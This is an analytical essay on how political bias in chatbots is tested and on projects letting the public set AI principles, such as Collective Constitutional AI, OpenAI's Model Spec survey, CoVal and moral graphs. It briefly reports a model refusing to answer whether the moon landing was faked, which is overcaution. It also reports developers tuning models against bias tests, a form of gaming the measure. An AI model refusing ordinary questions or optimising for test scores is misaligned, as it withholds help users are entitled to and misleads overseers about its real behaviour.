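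The version GSA issued around 1 October drops most references to the principles and becomes mandatory on 19 October. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* explains that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government also reserves the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

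China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral between political systems. They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages national unity, and require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should show that a model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permissible ones, so a provider cannot pass by having its model refuse everything sensitive. A labeller applying these rules would know which values the state wanted, whereas an American contractor has to guess what an official will consider ideological.

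### How developers and outsiders test for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of political bias, and both use a language model as the judge. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The judge model checks replies for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. But most replies have nothing to do with politics, and if one reply in 200 were political, 0.01 per cent of all replies would be 2 per cent of the political ones.

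Anthropic's November 2025 test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides of a topic, such as arguing for and against the same policy. A model passes if it helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 per cent, GPT-5 on 89 per cent and Llama 4 on 66 per cent. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the responses, differences of a few points between the leading models mean little.

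In an independent study from 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans whether answers from 24 models favoured Democrats or Republicans. Participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

| Test | What counts as neutral | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoiding five listed faults | A language model |
| Anthropic | Helping both sides equally well | A language model |
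| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Readers see no slant towards either party | American survey participants |
| Stray and colleagues | Both sides of an issue approve equally, and as much as possible | American survey participants |

These results can all be correct, because a chatbot may write equally good speeches for and against a tax and still lean one way when a user simply asks whether the tax is a good idea. Anthropic's test would not detect that lean, but ratings of default answers would. Readers' ratings can also be unreliable, because committed partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile to them.

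Stray and colleagues say that AI companies have responded to the 2025 order by tuning their models against such tests. Anthropic has also described using reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that would not identify it as conservative or liberal. Training towards a test is reasonable if the test captures what people want from a neutral chatbot, but a high score afterwards is weaker evidence of neutrality. The independent studies are harder to train towards because they rely on fresh human ratings, although Stray and colleagues have released their data and hope that others will automate the test.

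All four tests cover American politics, which is the main objection to them from outside the United States. Even within the United States, a single scale from liberal to conservative fits people's opinions poorly. In the data from Stray and colleagues, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to that scale. Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers publish separate descriptions of a model's leanings for different countries and languages.

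Disputes between countries are harder still. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. What a single answer for everyone should be, though it sounds fairer, depends on the definition of neutrality. Matching the combined population's views would favour Azerbaijan, which has more than three times as many people as Armenia, while equal approval would give both peoples the same influence over the wording.

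## Letting the public set the criterion

People who dispute what integrity requires may still agree on a fair way to decide how a chatbot should behave. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. One way to find such principles is through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites his argument in support of the best-known attempt to let the public write a chatbot's principles.

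The argument applies well to contested concepts because nobody can define them precisely without taking sides. The four labellers who would report the friend over the £40 claim might still accept a rule they had voted against if everyone had an equal say in it.

However, a fair procedure can produce a bad standard. If most members of a representative panel thought that people should protect friends who steal, whatever those friends had stolen, equal votes would not make that good advice. A coin toss would also treat both camps equally, yet few people would want to decide that way. The philosopher David Estlund uses the coin toss to argue that fairness alone cannot explain the authority of democratic decisions, and that we also expect voting to do better than chance.

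Supporters of public input can respond by setting limits in advance. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) suggests basing them on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, since many countries have accepted it, at least in law. But whoever sets the limits makes a value judgement before anyone votes, and people can also disagree about who should vote and how to count the votes. The case for a fair procedure is therefore strongest when every likely result is tolerable, as with the expenses claim.

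### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

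Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. It found two groups here, one nearly twice the size of the other. The organisers ranked each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which is the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only 40 per cent of the smaller group does. Nearly 80 per cent of all participants would agree, but the statement would score only 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed agreement from about 85 per cent of each.

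*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which understates the protection it gave the smaller group, since a bare majority was never enough. But the rule protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form a group of their own. A principle could still pass easily if one participant in twenty objected to it on religious grounds and those people were spread across both groups.

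This selection rule also tends to remove statements about the questions that most need a decision. If 60 per cent of each group agreed that a chatbot should advise talking to a friend before reporting her, the statement would score 0.36 and be excluded. "The AI should act with integrity" would probably pass, because both sides of the expenses dispute could support it while meaning different things. The labels would then depend on how the labelling model interprets "integrity". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles to the model, and that settling them would take much more human input.

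### How the public's model differed

The researchers compared the public's constitution with one that Anthropic had published for Claude. About half the ideas appeared in both. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear language and adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, such as being friendly, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

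They then trained one model on each constitution, keeping the base model, the human comparisons for helpfulness and every other setting the same.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 | 8.0 |

People rated helpfulness by comparing the models' replies, and the difference was too small to be significant. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The drop in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

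A comparison of how harmful people found the replies is harder to interpret. The two models' ratings differed by 22 points, meaning one would win about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. The paper calls the rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model people found safer.

The models also behaved differently on controversial subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. On opinion-poll questions, the public's model matched the answers of every political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Americans had asked for impartiality, and Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion.

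These results show that public input need not make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the model followed the public's wishes, because the researchers did not measure that directly. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution. The organisers also merged repeated ideas in the public's constitution but kept them in Anthropic's, where "harmless" appears six times. Since repetition gives an idea more weight in training, some of the difference between the models may come from this editing rather than from the content of the constitutions.

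### What the organisers decided

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about the decisions they made themselves. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They could not balance the sample by race, because the survey company did not track it. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution.

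They also decided which statements were relevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible reason, but the statement also expressed a view about loyalty and law that bears directly on cases like the expenses claim. A moderator could have kept that view by rewording the statement as a principle about advice.

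The organisers chose the length of the constitution too. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's version and took the public's 95 most widely supported ideas, partly because their training method had worked with a document of that size. Then they rewrote the statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". Two or three people independently sorted and merged the statements and settled their differences by discussion. This limits any one person's influence but doesn't show that participants would have approved the final text.

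Anthropic also decided how to use the public's constitution. It kept its own and, according to its March 2024 model card for Claude 3, added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In the study it published in August 2025, OpenAI instead asked people to judge examples, then looked for places where their judgements conflicted with its Model Spec. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had originally come from more than 50.

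Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. OpenAI generated three of the replies to represent different opinions about the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Representing different opinions makes it less likely that a participant will want a reply that isn't offered, although a language model still determined which opinions were represented.

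OpenAI then gave its GPT-5 Thinking model the Spec and had it rank the same replies. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure may overstate agreement with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have predicted people's choices partly from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the replies again without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be weak evidence that people agree with the Spec.

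OpenAI used both a researcher and an automated system to turn the disagreements into proposals. The researcher read people's explanations and suggested changes. The automated system proposed new wording, reran the rankings and kept the changes that brought the rankings closer to participants' choices. The researcher noticed some things the system missed, for example that people would value a chatbot recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals.

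Company staff then decided which proposals to accept. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on political content, refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, and deferred a proposal to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants judged one prompt at a time and could not see risks such as mass political manipulation. They had also considered erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

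Those are reasonable concerns, and a person ranking four replies has little chance to think about them. But they are also a criticism of the survey's design, because OpenAI could have described the risks to participants and asked them again. OpenAI says future studies need more context and more time for deliberation.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI said in October 2025 it would allow erotic content in ChatGPT, a change it had refused in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". OpenAI had not been elected to make either decision, and the survey did not bind it to either one.

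### Criteria written by participants

In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset built from the same study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated possible criteria for each prompt from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For each prompt, a shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria that do not conflict.

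The shorter version shows how editing can remove a disagreement. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full dataset had one criterion for giving arguments on both sides and another for taking a clear, one-sided stance. The shorter version kept only the first. On the expenses claim, the same process might keep "be kind about the friend" and "do not help hide the false claim", and drop whichever recommendation was less popular.

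Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. For example, one prompt came from a parent who wanted help explaining to a child the family's beliefs about being gay. The shorter version called for a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would welcome that affirmation, but it takes a side in a dispute the parent had raised.

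The scoring rule also contains value judgements. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If sixteen people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person adds and rates 10 has the same weight, because nobody else sees or rates it. The rule could preserve an insight that others had missed, or give one participant's eccentric wish as much influence as a group's moderate preference.

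The researchers tested the criteria on new replies to 140 prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. The scores put two replies in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Written criteria are thus only a rough guide to what any one person wants, though they predict the group's preferences somewhat better.

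### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman say they think that votes on slogans and policies make disagreement look deeper than it is. Their method, moral graph elicitation, involves asking people what they pay attention to when making a choice.

Participants first discuss a difficult prompt with a chatbot, which asks what they would want an AI to attend to when answering. The chatbot then condenses the conversation into a "values card", a short list of those considerations. Next, participants read about somebody in a particular situation who switches from acting on one value to acting on another, and they say whether the person became wiser. Each answer adds an arrow to a diagram, called a moral graph, pointing from the less wise value to the wiser one in that situation. The values with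 the most support from these arrows then guide the model.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive prompts, including one asking for advice about abortion. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the resulting graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled them experts.

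In the expenses case, a labeller who favours talking to the friend first might say she attends to whether the friend has a chance to explain and put things right. One who favours reporting might attend to whether somebody else could get the blame. These concerns are compatible, and both labellers may agree that the first matters more after a single small lapse and the second if an innocent colleague is under suspicion. The method would then reveal an agreement that a vote on "loyalty or honesty" would hide.

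But the ten labellers may already agree about the circumstances. Suppose they all accept that this is the friend's first false claim and that nobody else is under suspicion, but six still think it wiser to attend to the friendship and four to the employer's trust. The graph then records a six-to-four split, and somebody must decide whether to follow the majority. "Wiser" is also a term of praise, like "common sense", and people can use it differently. A language model helps write the cards and stories, so its wording may also influence which value looks wise.

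The reported figures mostly measure satisfaction with the process. People can feel well represented and still disagree about the advice. Supporters of fair procedures would hope for this result, but the figures don't show that the underlying conflict has gone. The 2024 paper covers collecting and reconciling values, and leaves training a model to later work.

### The case for diverse feedback groups

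González Barman and colleagues argue that diverse feedback would make models more accurate as well as fairer. Their argument draws on philosophers of science such as Helen Longino, who treats knowledge as the product of a community. People in different social positions notice different things, and they often recognise an assumption only when someone who doesn't share it objects. Primatologists, for instance, long emphasised the role of males in shaping social hierarchies, a bias that became apparent after more women entered the field.

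A similar benefit is plausible for the expenses claim. A junior employee might point out that managers pad their own claims without consequence, and the owner of a small firm might explain what £40 means in a bad month. These contributions could improve both replies, but they would not by themselves show how to weigh friendship against honesty, even once everyone had heard them. The argument from knowledge therefore supports consulting more people but does not establish how a developer should decide.

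The philosophers make four demands of developers:

- explain openly which perspectives and values their labellers should represent, and seek out marginalised groups;
- let a diverse panel set the labelling instructions and monitor how people apply them;
- try formats in which labellers discuss their differences and revise their judgements;
- build preference models that preserve disagreement, and try giving more weight to people with relevant expertise and a record of trustworthiness.

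Giving extra weight to expertise is hard to reconcile with treating labellers as equal representatives of the public, because somebody must decide who counts as an expert on loyalty. González Barman and colleagues also want to keep racist and sexist values out of the instructions, but admit that this boundary is difficult to draw. They support their proposals with philosophical argument and examples from other fields, and did not test whether such a panel would produce a better chatbot.

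### Who takes part, and who must comply

Small samples limit how well any of these projects can represent the public. If a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had an average of about 37 participants each. Even a random sample of 37 people would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and OpenAI's sample was limited to people who chose to take part and could read English. The study can help identify questions on which people might disagree with the Spec, but it cannot establish what people in Kenya or Japan want.

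A separate problem is that the Collective Constitutional AI participants were all American. Huang and colleagues say that other publics might choose different principles. OpenAI suggests that future work might produce several sets of defaults for people with different values. This would avoid imposing one country's answer on another, but the company would have to decide which users get which set.

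Open participation also makes manipulation easier. Anthropic recruited its participants through a survey company, which makes it hard for an organised group to join in large numbers. If anyone could join, saboteurs could exploit the rule that protects minorities. For example, if 90 per cent of each of two groups support a statement, its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If an organised campaign is large enough to form a third group, in which only 5 per cent support the statement, the score falls to 0.81 × 0.05, or about 0.04. González Barman and colleagues recommend screening and monitoring, but concede that monitors may struggle to tell a rule-breaker from somebody with unfamiliar values.

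Neither company was obliged to follow what people told it, so in Coyne's terms both projects mainly supplied evidence about public opinion. He thinks Collective Constitutional AI combines evidence with authority, because the labelling model extends the judgements of a representative body rather than those of the designers. That describes the experimental model well, but Anthropic could still choose what its products would use.

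A developer could accept a limited obligation by naming a few disputed questions in advance, giving a representative group time and expert advice, and promising either to adopt the group's answer or to publish its reasons for refusing. Coyne cautions that handing decisions to others can leave nobody clearly responsible for the harm a chatbot causes. But the developer would still choose the questions, train the model and profit from it, so it could reasonably remain responsible for the results even where the public had set the standard.
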